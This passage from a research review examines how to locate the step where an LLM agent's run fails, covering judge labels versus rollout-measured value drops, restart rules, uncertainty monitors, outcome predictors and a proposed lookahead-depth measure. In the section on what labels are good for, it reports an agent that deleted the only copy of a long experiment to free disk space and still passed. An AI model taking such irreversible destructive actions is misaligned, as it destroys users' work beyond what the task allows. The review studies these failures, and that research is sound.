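Rahman and colleagues conclude that judges can tell whether a run failed much more easily than where it failed, but only on the science tasks did detection clearly beat a baseline that flags every run. They measure detection with F1, which combines the share of failures a judge flags with the share of its flags that are right. On the science tasks, detection scored 80.0% and the baseline 54.3%. The best scores were 69.9% on software bugs and 88.2% on terminal tasks, where the baseline would score 67.5% and 85.7% because so many of the runs failed. GPT-5.5, the best detector on software bugs, flagged about 55% of the correct runs.

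### Labels against measured curves

Shen and colleagues gave the Traverse instructions to four OpenAI models and asked them to judge the 47 failed runs that had measured curves, mixed with 10 successful ones. Each reading cost roughly 4 to 20 US cents. They then ran at least 16 continuations from just before and just after each labelled step.

| Judge | "No mistake" in a failed run | Successful runs flagged | Labels with no measured drop | Labels on the decisive step |
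|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 47 | 4 of 10 | 21 of 36 | 1 |
| o3 | 13 of 47 | 3 of 10 | 26 of 34 | 0 |
| All four | 26 of 188 | 23 of 40 | 107 of 162 | 7 |

The two newest judges gave the same answer for 52 of the 57 runs, so the totals count most of their answers twice. Of the 95 distinct labelled steps, 64 showed no drop and only four showed a drop of 0.2 or more.

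Judges tend to mark the place where a wrong idea becomes visible in the text. In the Matplotlib run described earlier, the decisive step was step 6. Three judges chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth chose step 49, where a test passed. Overall, 31% of the judges' labels fell on edits, compared with 6% of the decisive steps.

Measurement noise explains only part of the mismatch. With 16 continuations on each side, a real fall from 0.5 to 0.4 would show up as no drop about a third of the time. In simulations, the sampling schedule finds the decisive step only about 28% of the time, so even a perfect judge would match the estimated step at about that rate. The judges' labels matched it only 4% of the time.

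The judges' labels were still better than chance. On average, the three steps centred on a GPT-6 judge's label contained 16% of the run's total loss, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5's label, 7% for the agent's first edit and 4% for a random step.

Claude Opus 5.5 and a human with a software background also labelled 30 of the failed runs and the 10 successful ones, without knowing the outcomes. They raised far fewer false alarms, with one flagging a single successful run and the other none. But Shen and colleagues found no drop in the agent's chance of success at 5 of the 10 human labels they could check, or at 9 of Claude's 12. Someone who can tell a good run from a bad one may still miss the step where the agent's chances fell. One human and ten measured labels are only weak evidence about human annotators in general.

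Labels also did little to speed up the search for the decisive step. In simulations, Shen and colleagues first checked the step GPT-6.1 Sol had labeled and stopped if the drop there was at least 0.25. This worked in 40 of 940 attempts and reduced the average number of continuations only from 276 to 255. The test was hard to pass because most of these runs contain no drop that large.

### Restarting at a label

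A label that showed where a run was lost should also mark a good place to abandon the run and start again. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the first step at which a fresh run, limited to the number of steps remaining, has a probability of success at least 0.10 higher than continuing. They used their curves and the original runs to estimate how well different restart rules would work.

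| Where the agent restarts | Average step | Success on runs that had failed | Success on all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0 | 0.44 |
| Measured restart point | 7 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Measured decisive step | 29 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Certified point of no return | 43 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 19 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra's label | 19 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5's label | 39 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
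| o3's label | 44 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Always at step 10 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The measured restart point raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while every judge's labels lowered it. Restarting at the two GPT-6 judges' labels rescued slightly more of the failed runs than the measured restart point did, but it lowered expected success overall because it also restarted most of the successful runs. Shen and colleagues had no curves for successful runs, so they assumed that the measured rules would never restart one. Under the same assumption, the GPT-6 labels would probably have done about as well as the measured restart point. The comparison therefore mainly shows the harm of restarting successful runs, and is little evidence about the benefit of locating the right step.

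Thirteen of the 30 restart points were at step 0, where the value of continuing and the value of a fresh run both equal the pass rate, so the apparent gain at those points must be sampling error. To check the estimates, Shen and colleagues ran 240 real restarts from the measured points. Of these, 39% succeeded, compared with a predicted 45% and an estimated 26% for continuing. The 26% is probably too low, because the rule selects points where that estimate happens to be low. Shen and colleagues tested the judges' labels using only the curves, not real restarts.

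### What labels are good for

Rollouts show which steps changed this agent's odds of passing this test, but a person may want to fix an error even if it didn't affect those odds. If an agent makes the same bad edit in every rollout, its odds don't drop when it makes the edit, but someone reading the transcript can still spot the error and correct it.

A run that passes the test may also have done serious damage. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, three quarters of them irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long experiment to make room, and then passed. The prefix value may even have risen when it deleted the experiment. A keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so finding them required reading the whole run.

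Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on human labels and used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on the terminal benchmark and from 75.6% to 78.0% on software bugs. Choosing an attempt requires recognizing a good run, so the gain does not show that Scout's labels mark the steps that mattered.

### The agent's own uncertainty

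A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so measuring its uncertainty takes at most a few extra passes through the model. This requires access to those probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tested whether uncertainty shows when and where to help an agent. They took 1,864 runs by two open-weight agents on app tasks, household tasks in a text game, and online shopping. At every step except the last, they tried four kinds of help and let the agent finish each time:

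- a prompt to reflect on its progress
- feedback from a critic
- a next action written by a stronger model
- memory-based guidance, which is advice drawn from a list of common failure patterns

This produced about 82,000 continuations, including continuations of runs that had originally succeeded.

On the app tasks, a classifier that combined 14 measures of uncertainty told failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of up to 0.73. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. This is a moderate result, and the classifier saw each run in full.

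Uncertainty was much worse at showing which steps would benefit from help. Li and colleagues ranked the steps within each failed run by uncertainty and by how much memory-based guidance improved the result. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.15 for the best uncertainty measure, the model's own probability that its step was correct. That measure was one of the weakest detectors of failure for one agent, and for the other, higher uncertainty was associated with success.

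The true correlation may be higher than the measured one, because each combination of step and help had only one continuation. Luck therefore affects the ranking of the steps, and even a perfect signal would not match it exactly.

On successful runs, however, help at a random step lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other. Part of this drop would happen without any help, because an agent that redoes the second half of a successful run sometimes fails.

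Li and colleagues then trained a monitor to predict the effect of help from all 14 measures, with a limit on how many successful runs it could disturb. It improved results in all 12 settings they tried, by 7.8 points on average. On the app tasks, where one agent succeeded 69.0% of the time without help, they also compared different training targets for a monitor that chose the step after the run had finished:

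| What the monitor learned to predict | Success with its help |
|---|---|
| Whether the run failed | 69.3% |
| Whether a judge considered the step correct | 71.6% |
| The prefix value without help | 71.4% |
| The measured effect of help at that step | 73.4% |

Even prefix values were not the best guide to where help works, because a low value may mean that nothing can save the run, and a high one leaves little to gain. The first error a judge found was usually in the last third of a recoverable run, while help worked best in the middle. But the differences are only about as large as the variation between repeated tests. The best target also requires the whole table of continuations, and the monitor takes little compute to use but a lot to train.

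Prompting the agent to rate its confidence is simpler and works with any model, but one of the two agents reported full confidence at 86% of its steps.

### Predicting the outcome during a run

A trained predictor can save compute by stopping a failing run early. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor, with 0.6 billion parameters, that reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. It adds at most 0.6% to the compute. Training it took 11 runs on each of 350 software bugs. The table compares the monitor with a rule based only on the number of steps. Both were applied to an agent built on the same model as Shen and colleagues' stronger agent.

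| Limit on successful runs stopped by mistake | Failures caught by the monitor | Failures caught by step count | Tokens saved by the monitor | Tokens saved by step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.5% | 19.8% | 20.4% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 45.5% | 29.9% | 28.0% | 22.1% |
| 25% | 68.3% | 50.9% | 49.0% | 33.7% |

The monitor is clearly better, but much of its success comes from detecting hard tasks and long runs. At the 25% limit, a version without access to the agent's recent steps still caught 56.3% of failures. This fits the earlier finding that outcomes vary mostly between tasks.

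Stopping a run is worthwhile only if its replacement does better. At the 25% limit, the figures imply that the monitor stopped 194 of 500 test runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch rescued about 23 of the runs that would have failed and lost about 22 of those that would have succeeded, so overall success rose by only 0.2 points. A run that is likely to fail can still contain useful work, and Wang and colleagues also tried giving the new attempt the old code edits, which it could inspect, use or ignore. This rescued about 33 runs and lost about 7, raising success from 66.6% to 71.8%, but used 44% more tokens.

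*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) uses a stricter test. It compares runs of the same task, so its predictor cannot succeed by recognizing hard tasks. The predictor converts each action and observation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares a new run with the average successful run and the average failed one. With about 33 labelled runs per task, it reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.95 on completed runs, depending on the benchmark and the agent. These labelled runs are themselves rollouts from the start of the task, so the method still needs rollouts.

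Predictions during a run were less accurate. With a 90% confidence threshold for stopping, the predictor ended 45% of customer-service runs early, was right 84% of the time, and saved 20% of the steps. For function-calling runs, the figures were 37%, 90%, and 16%. On medical diagnosis, it did little better than chance. The predictor also worked for agents it had not been trained on, but not for new benchmarks.

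These experiments test whether a predictor can predict the outcome, not whether its score falls at the step where the agent's chances fell. A predictor could do well on the first test and badly on the second. Gill and colleagues, for example, use the agent's actions and their results but leave out its reasoning. In the Matplotlib run, the agent's chances began to fall with a wrong thought behind a harmless search, so a predictor without access to the reasoning might not give a lower score until much later.

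### Simple rules

Counting steps takes almost no computation and gives some indication of whether a run will fail. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) found that failed runs by three coding agents were consistently longer than successful ones. But length signals failure only once a run is already long, so the step-count rule saves fewer tokens than the monitor. Checking whether the agent found the right file is less useful, because the agent found it in 72% to 81% of the failed runs.

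The first edit is a poor guess for the decisive step, but most decisive steps came at or before it. A researcher with few rollouts could therefore begin with the steps up to and including the first edit.

Earlier attempts at the same task can also suggest where to start rollouts. *SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked two models to compare a successful and a failed attempt at each of 43 software issues and find the first meaningful difference in their decisions. One model found a usable comparison for 26 issues and the other for 31, with 20 in common. Using past attempts to choose where to try alternative actions produced training data that improved another model by 1.6 points on a coding benchmark, compared with 0.3 points when the places were chosen at random. However, finding where two attempts differ doesn't measure how much that decision mattered.

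### When a cheap signal is enough

A step limit is a sensible first choice for stopping hopeless runs, and a trained monitor is worth the effort if the agent does the same kind of work many times. Either one needs testing on successful runs from the same agent, because false alarms can cancel the whole benefit. If the task has a reliable test and it is practical to let the agent finish, running the test is better than predicting its result.

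A judge or a human reader is better than rollouts at finding bad habits, unsafe actions and faked results, because these may not affect the chance of success. The most direct evidence about when to help an agent comes from trying that kind of help at different steps of both failed and successful runs. A monitor can then learn from the results.

Showing that a particular step caused the agent to fail still requires rollouts, though not always a full curve. If a judge has named a step, a researcher can run continuations from just before and just after it and compare their success rates, which takes few rollouts if the drop is large. A clear drop confirms that the step mattered for this agent. If there is none, the failure may have come from another step, and the researcher has to keep searching.

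## Estimating how much lookahead an agent task needs

A clear drop in value shows that a step mattered, but not how far ahead the agent had to look. In the calendar example, comparing actions at depth 1 would have prevented the bad edit, while writing the script looked better than the alternative only at depth 3. Telling such cases apart requires comparing actions at several depths, as GORP does in games. GORP tries every action and lets a random policy finish the episode. Neither step works for an agent that writes commands, because there are practically unlimited commands to try and random text almost never completes a task.

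Nobody appears to have published an adaptation of GORP for language-model agents, so the procedure below is a proposal that no experiment has tested.

### A proposed procedure

1. Fix the base policy, the budget, the success test and the unit of action, such as one tool call.
2. Choose the points to test from both successful and failed runs. Random points show how often the task needs lookahead, and points just before a large value drop show whether that loss had to do with lookahead.
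3. At each point, sample $c$ candidate actions from the base policy and merge any that do the same thing.
4. For depth 1, execute each candidate, run $m$ rollouts after it, and pick the candidate with the highest success rate.
5. For depth 2, sample $c$ follow-up actions after each candidate, run $m$ rollouts after each pair, and pick the first action of the best pair. For depth 3, do the same with sequences of three actions.
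6. Let the search at each depth choose the next three actions, one at a time, and let the base policy finish. Measure the success rate with fresh rollouts.
7. Report the smallest depth $k$ beyond which the choices stop improving and success stops rising by more than a tolerance set in advance.

In symbols, let $C(h)$ be the candidates sampled after history $h$, and let $h'$ be the history once the agent has taken action $a$ and seen the result. The score of an action is

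$$Q^1(h,a)=\Pr[\,Y=1\mid h,a,\pi\,],\qquad Q^{k}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'\in C(h')}Q^{k-1}(h',a')\Big]$$

This is the Q-value iteration behind GORP, except that it samples actions instead of trying all of them and uses the agent instead of the random policy. If a command can return different results, the researcher has to run it several times and search again after each result, because the best next action may depend on the result.

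Step 6 gives every depth the same number of choices. If the base policy took over after the first action, no deeper search could beat depth 1, because depth 1 picks the action with the best results when the base policy takes over next. If a depth-2 search chose two actions and a depth-1 search only one, the deeper search would have an unfair advantage, even on a task where every good choice is obvious at the time.

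*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta et al., 2026) tested the nearest published method, a form of the depth-1 comparison that takes less compute. At each turn of a terminal task, one model wrote four or eight candidate actions, and a second model picked one without running any of them. Success rose by 5–10%. Two candidates did about as well as one, which suggests using at least four in a rollout version too. The second model was always stronger than the first, so part of the gain may come from its knowledge of the tasks.

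Bhandari and colleagues also prove that such a method produces an agent at least as good as the base policy if the agent's actions have an average advantage of zero or more over the states it visits. The result holds however the actions are chosen, so it also covers a depth-1 search with rollouts. A deeper search may pick an action that has a negative advantage because the base policy would handle the next steps badly. The search can still meet the condition if its own later actions make up for the loss.

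### When depth 1 picks the wrong action

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, L and R. After L, it succeeds with probability 0.60 whatever it does next. After R, it can make a good move, which succeeds with probability 0.95, or a bad one, which succeeds with probability 0.10. The base policy makes the good move 20% of the time. The three success rates come from randomness in the environment that the agent can't control, so the best it can do is choose R and then make the good move.

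At depth 1, L scores 0.60 and R scores $0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.10=0.27$, so the search picks L. More rollouts would only confirm these two numbers. At depth 2, the best pair of actions starting with R scores 0.95, so the search picks R.

Even for a fixed task, the required depth depends on how well the agent follows up. If the agent makes the good move with probability $g$, R scores $0.10+0.85g$ at depth 1. This exceeds 0.60 when $g$ is above about 0.59, so depth 1 is then enough.

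Depth 1 is guaranteed to be enough in deterministic tasks where the only outcomes are success and failure. That guarantee does not help here, because L and R both keep success possible and differ only in the highest probability of success they allow.

Value drops are misleading in this example. If the agent first chooses L or R equally often, its chance of success starts at 0.435. Choosing R lowers it to 0.27, a drop of 0.165, even though R is the optimal action. If the agent then makes the bad move and fails, the remaining drops are 0.17 and 0.10. The drops from R and the bad move are so close that a search with 32 rollouts per prefix could easily identify R as the decisive step. An agent trained to avoid steps with large drops would learn to avoid R, and would get less practice at the good move.

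The same reasoning applies to any real drop that is not due to bad luck. A drop means that the action did worse than the agent's average choice at that point, so some alternative must have scored higher at depth 1. A depth-1 comparison with accurate scores would reject every such step, even one very early in a long run. Deeper lookahead is needed at steps like L, which raise the agent's chance of success but leave a better plan unused.

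### Cost and lucky winners

With four candidates and 32 rollouts for each sequence, the number of rollouts needed for one decision quadruples with each extra level of lookahead. The table's last column shows the success rate the winning sequence would appear to have if every sequence really succeeded half the time.

| Depth | Sequences compared | Rollouts per decision | Apparent success of the winner |
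|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 128 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 16 | 512 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 64 | 2,048 | 0.71 |

Reporting the winners' scores would therefore make deeper search look better on a task where no choice matters. Fresh rollouts after the chosen actions would bring all three figures back to about 0.5.

Fresh rollouts correct the chosen sequence's reported success rate, but the search may still have chosen the wrong sequence. Suppose one sequence succeeds 70% of the time and all the others 50%. With 32 rollouts per sequence, the search picks the best one about 88% of the time when there are three others, 69% when there are 15 and 47% when there are 63. A deeper search can therefore choose a worse sequence than a shallow one because it compares more noisy scores. If success stops rising at depth 2, a researcher should repeat the depth-3 search with more rollouts per sequence before concluding that the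 task needs no more lookahead.

Step 6 requires three decisions at each depth, which adds up to 8,064 rollouts per point, not counting the fresh ones. Shen and colleagues measured the main features of a whole failure curve with about 276. The full procedure is practical only for a few points or for tasks with short runs. One way to reduce the number of rollouts is to run 8 for every sequence first, which takes 512 at depth 3, and then run more only for the leading sequences. Another is to skip depth 3, which reduces the total to 1,920 per point.

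Stopping at depth 3 is a compromise to limit compute. In games with sticky actions, Laidlaw and colleagues found many environments that could be approximately solved at a depth between 2 and 5 but not at depth 1. Equal results at depths 1 and 2 don't rule out a benefit from looking further ahead, because a plan may help only when the agent gets three actions right in a row.

### Actions the agent does not propose

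GORP evaluates every action, while this procedure evaluates only those the base policy samples. After R, four samples miss the good move 41% of the time. When they do, the depth-2 search evaluates only bad moves there, picks L, and shows no benefit from looking further ahead. Fourteen samples bring the chance of a miss below 5%, but a depth-2 search with 14 candidates at each level takes 6,272 rollouts.

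Sampling works worst in the cases that need deeper lookahead. Depth 2 matters after R because the agent seldom makes the good move, which also means that the move seldom appears among the sampled candidates. If the agent never takes an action, such as writing the script in some versions of the calendar agent, sampling won't find it at any depth.

A stronger model can propose extra candidate actions, which may include options that the agent misses. The result then describes what the agent could do with advice. It may also understate the value of those options, because an agent can fail to follow through on an action it would not have taken itself. Reporting results separately for the agent's candidates and the stronger model's would show how much of the measured benefit depends on outside help.

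### Why the result is a depth and not an effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues' measure adds a second term to the depth, $\log_A m$, which converts the number of rollouts, $m$, into an equivalent number of steps. This works when the game fixes $A$, the number of available actions. But if an action is a 20-token command from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $A$ is $10^{100}$ and $\log_A 32$ is about 0.015, so the number of rollouts would hardly affect the measure.

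Using the number of candidates in place of $A$ doesn't solve the problem, because the researcher chooses that number. With 32 rollouts, the term is 2.5 for four candidates and 1.25 for 16, so the effective horizon at depth 1 would be 3.5 or 2.25. It is clearer to report $k$, $c$ and $m$ separately, along with the action gap, which measures how close the decisions were.

The unit of action also affects $k$. If an agent can write the script, run it and print the intermediate times in a single command, a plan that took three actions now takes one. A depth of 2 in tool calls therefore can't be compared with a depth of 2 in tokens or in whole subtasks.

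Recent papers on agents use "effective horizon" and similar terms differently, usually for an amount of interaction. *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* (2026) defines the effective action horizon of a run as the total number of tokens in its actions. This measures computation, and it rises if the agent writes longer commands. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) uses "effective horizon" in connection with the length of the runs a model learns from. Training on longer runs helped on tasks that required recovering from errors, but on one simple text-editor task it reduced successes from 5 of 8 attempts to 3 of 8 and made the runs nearly twice as long.

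In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe an "effective interaction frontier", the number of interactions beyond which a higher limit no longer raises success. They track it during training using the 90th percentile of successful run lengths. Like $k$, the frontier depends on both the task and the agent, and marks a point beyond which more stops helping. But the frontier measures how many interactions are useful, while $k$ measures how far ahead the agent needs to look. An agent that renames a function across four hundred files, one at a time, needs many interactions but a lookahead depth of only 1.

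*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the required horizon, the number of operations a task needs, from the realized horizon, the number the agent performs, because repeated failures can stretch a task of 20 operations to 80. Neither number measures how far ahead the agent had to look.

### What a low depth can mean

If searching to depth 1 does as well as searching to depth 3, the task may consist of locally obvious choices, or the agent may already plan in the reasoning it writes before each action. The search may instead have had too few candidates or rollouts to find the better plan.

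One check is how often the base policy takes the action that the search picks. If it nearly always does, outside search adds nothing at that point, and the agent already has any foresight the task requires. Another check is to repeat the rollouts from the same points with the same candidate actions, but have them finished by a weaker agent or by the same model with its reasoning switched off. If $k$ stays at 1 for all of these agents, the task itself probably needs little lookahead. If $k$ rises, the original agent was supplying something that the weaker one lacks, but this need not be foresight. In the example, a high value of $g$ shows only that the agent plays well after R, not that it foresaw the good move when it chose R.

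Reasoning that looks like planning is weak evidence that an agent plans. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) extracted the moves that language models considered in 9,696 reasoning traces from games of four-in-a-row, played on a 4-by-9 board. Averaged across models, the deepest line of play in a trace was 1.78 moves long, counting both players' moves, while earlier work inferred a depth of 4 to 6 for people. A formula that scored only the position right after each candidate move predicted every model's choices better than one that used the full lines.

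Chen and colleagues then deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and let them choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move, along with the final decision, changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. When they restored only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Also restoring the deeper analysis made almost no difference. However, a paragraph about the immediate move may include a conclusion the model reached through deeper analysis, so that analysis could have mattered more than this test suggests. The experiment covers only one game.

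Training can build useful foresight into an agent. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) presents a model that generates a picture of the result of each planned action before acting. One test environment was Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that a wrong push can make unsolvable. After training on puzzles with two boxes, the model solved 40% of puzzles with four, seeing the real board only once every five moves. A version trained to write the moves without the pictures solved 2%. The first model solved only 1% when the researchers replaced its pictures with blank ones.

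After further training with reinforcement learning, the same model explored alternatives more often at decisions where a mistake could make the puzzle unsolvable. If such an agent were the base policy, rollouts might well show that depth 1 is enough, even though planning ahead clearly helps in Sokoban. The low $k$ would then be due to the agent's skill rather than to an easy puzzle.

Imagining futures takes far fewer resources than running rollouts, but imagined futures are not accurate enough to replace rollouts in a measurement. In Pacman, the model succeeded 37% of the time with its own pictures and 81% with correct ones. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) lets a model decide before each action how many steps to imagine. That number is the model's guess at the depth it needs, and checking the guess requires real continuations.

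### Short-sighted choices

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that agents fail for lack of lookahead. It argues that an agent reasoning step by step takes whatever looks best at the moment, commits early and rarely recovers. The main experiments used questions that an agent answers by moving through a network of facts, from one person or place to the next. Each network contained at least one path to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure.

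Wang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the next move. The single-step agent took the move with the best immediate score. Beam search kept the eight partial paths with the best total scores. A lookahead agent followed each option for two steps before choosing. The fourth method, FLARE, explored a tree of paths up to three steps deep, had a language model score whole paths, and searched again after every move. They also built traps, which are moves that score well at first but lead to dead ends.

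| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after the first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Averaged over three sets of questions, accuracy was 71.5% for the single-step agent, 74.7% for beam search, 77.6% for the lookahead agent and 83.2% for FLARE. Considering consequences clearly helped, but FLARE differs from the lookahead agent in scoring and search method as well as depth, so its gain over that agent can't be attributed to the third step. The early errors are also less striking than they seem, because most questions needed only one to four moves.

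Another test by Wang and colleagues suggests that the traps did not require deep lookahead in GORP's sense. When they forced a correct first move, all the strategies they compared performed about equally well, and when they forced a trap, all of them failed. The single-step agent could therefore continue well enough after a correct start, so running it to the end after each possible first move would have produced better results after the correct one, at depth 1.

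The two kinds of depth differ because lookahead in these experiments stops after a few steps, while GORP's rollouts continue to the end. Wang and colleagues prove that stopping early can be costly. In their construction, the good and bad paths look identical for $k$ steps, and then only the good one pays a reward. Over $H$ steps, an agent that looks $k$ steps ahead can miss

$$\left\lfloor\frac{H-1}{k+1}\right\rfloor$$

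such rewards, which is 20 for a 61-step task and a lookahead of 2. A rollout to the end would reveal the difference at depth 1, because the reward arrives automatically after the right choice.

Avoiding an irreversible mistake does not always require deep search either. *TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe et al., 2026) describes a Sokoban position where pushing a box to the right looks like progress but leaves it stuck against a wall. Every run that starts with this push fails, while some runs with other first moves succeed, so comparing four complete runs with different first moves is enough to avoid this push. Using searches of this kind to collect better training data raised success by up to 15 percentage points. Because that is the maximum across several search methods and tasks, it does not show what search depth was needed.

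The argument that agents lack the ability to plan is even weaker for agents that have learned to reason before they act. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time, while an agent trained with reinforcement learning that reasoned before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE's search. The main experiments also used 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are far weaker than current agents.

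### Execution errors

Agents can also fail long tasks that require no foresight at all. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separate planning, which is deciding what steps to take, from execution, which is carrying them out. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is

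$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. A small improvement in per-step accuracy can therefore look like a large improvement in the ability to handle long tasks.

To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The instructions contained the plan and the necessary knowledge, and looking ahead would not have helped. Most of the models got the first step almost always right, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

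The models also became less accurate as the task went on. The growing length of the text caused part of the decline, and earlier mistakes made it worse. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even for larger models. A wrong total can therefore lower a prefix value both by being wrong and by making later errors more likely.

Models that reason before answering did not show this second effect. In a version of the test that puts many steps into a single turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps. The steady decline therefore applies to older models or models with reasoning switched off, and when agents that reason fail at long tasks, the cause may be different.

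Task length can also cause problems during training. Kim, Cho and colleagues (*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, 2026) built tasks that followed the same decision rules and differed only in the number of actions required. Training became unstable as the tasks grew longer, because the agents rarely found a successful sequence and could not identify which actions had mattered. Bundling several steps into one action and splitting the goal into subgoals both made training more stable. According to the paper's summary, this worked on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. An agent trained on long tasks may therefore perform badly even if every choice is easy to judge at the time.

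Each experiment shows that its cause of failure is real, but uses tasks designed to bring that cause out. The traps penalize an agent for trusting first impressions, and the running total requires no planning. Neither result shows how common either kind of failure is in ordinary work.

The coding failures that Shen and colleagues measured don't clearly fit either explanation. In the Matplotlib run, the agent lost nearly all its remaining chance of success when it searched for the wrong class. It carried out the search correctly, so this was not an execution error. Other actions at that point must have led to success more often, so a depth-1 comparison would have rejected the search. But that comparison might also have missed a better plan that only a deeper one could find. Testing for such a plan would require new continuations from step 5, some with the first two actions fixed before the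 agent takes over and others with the first three.
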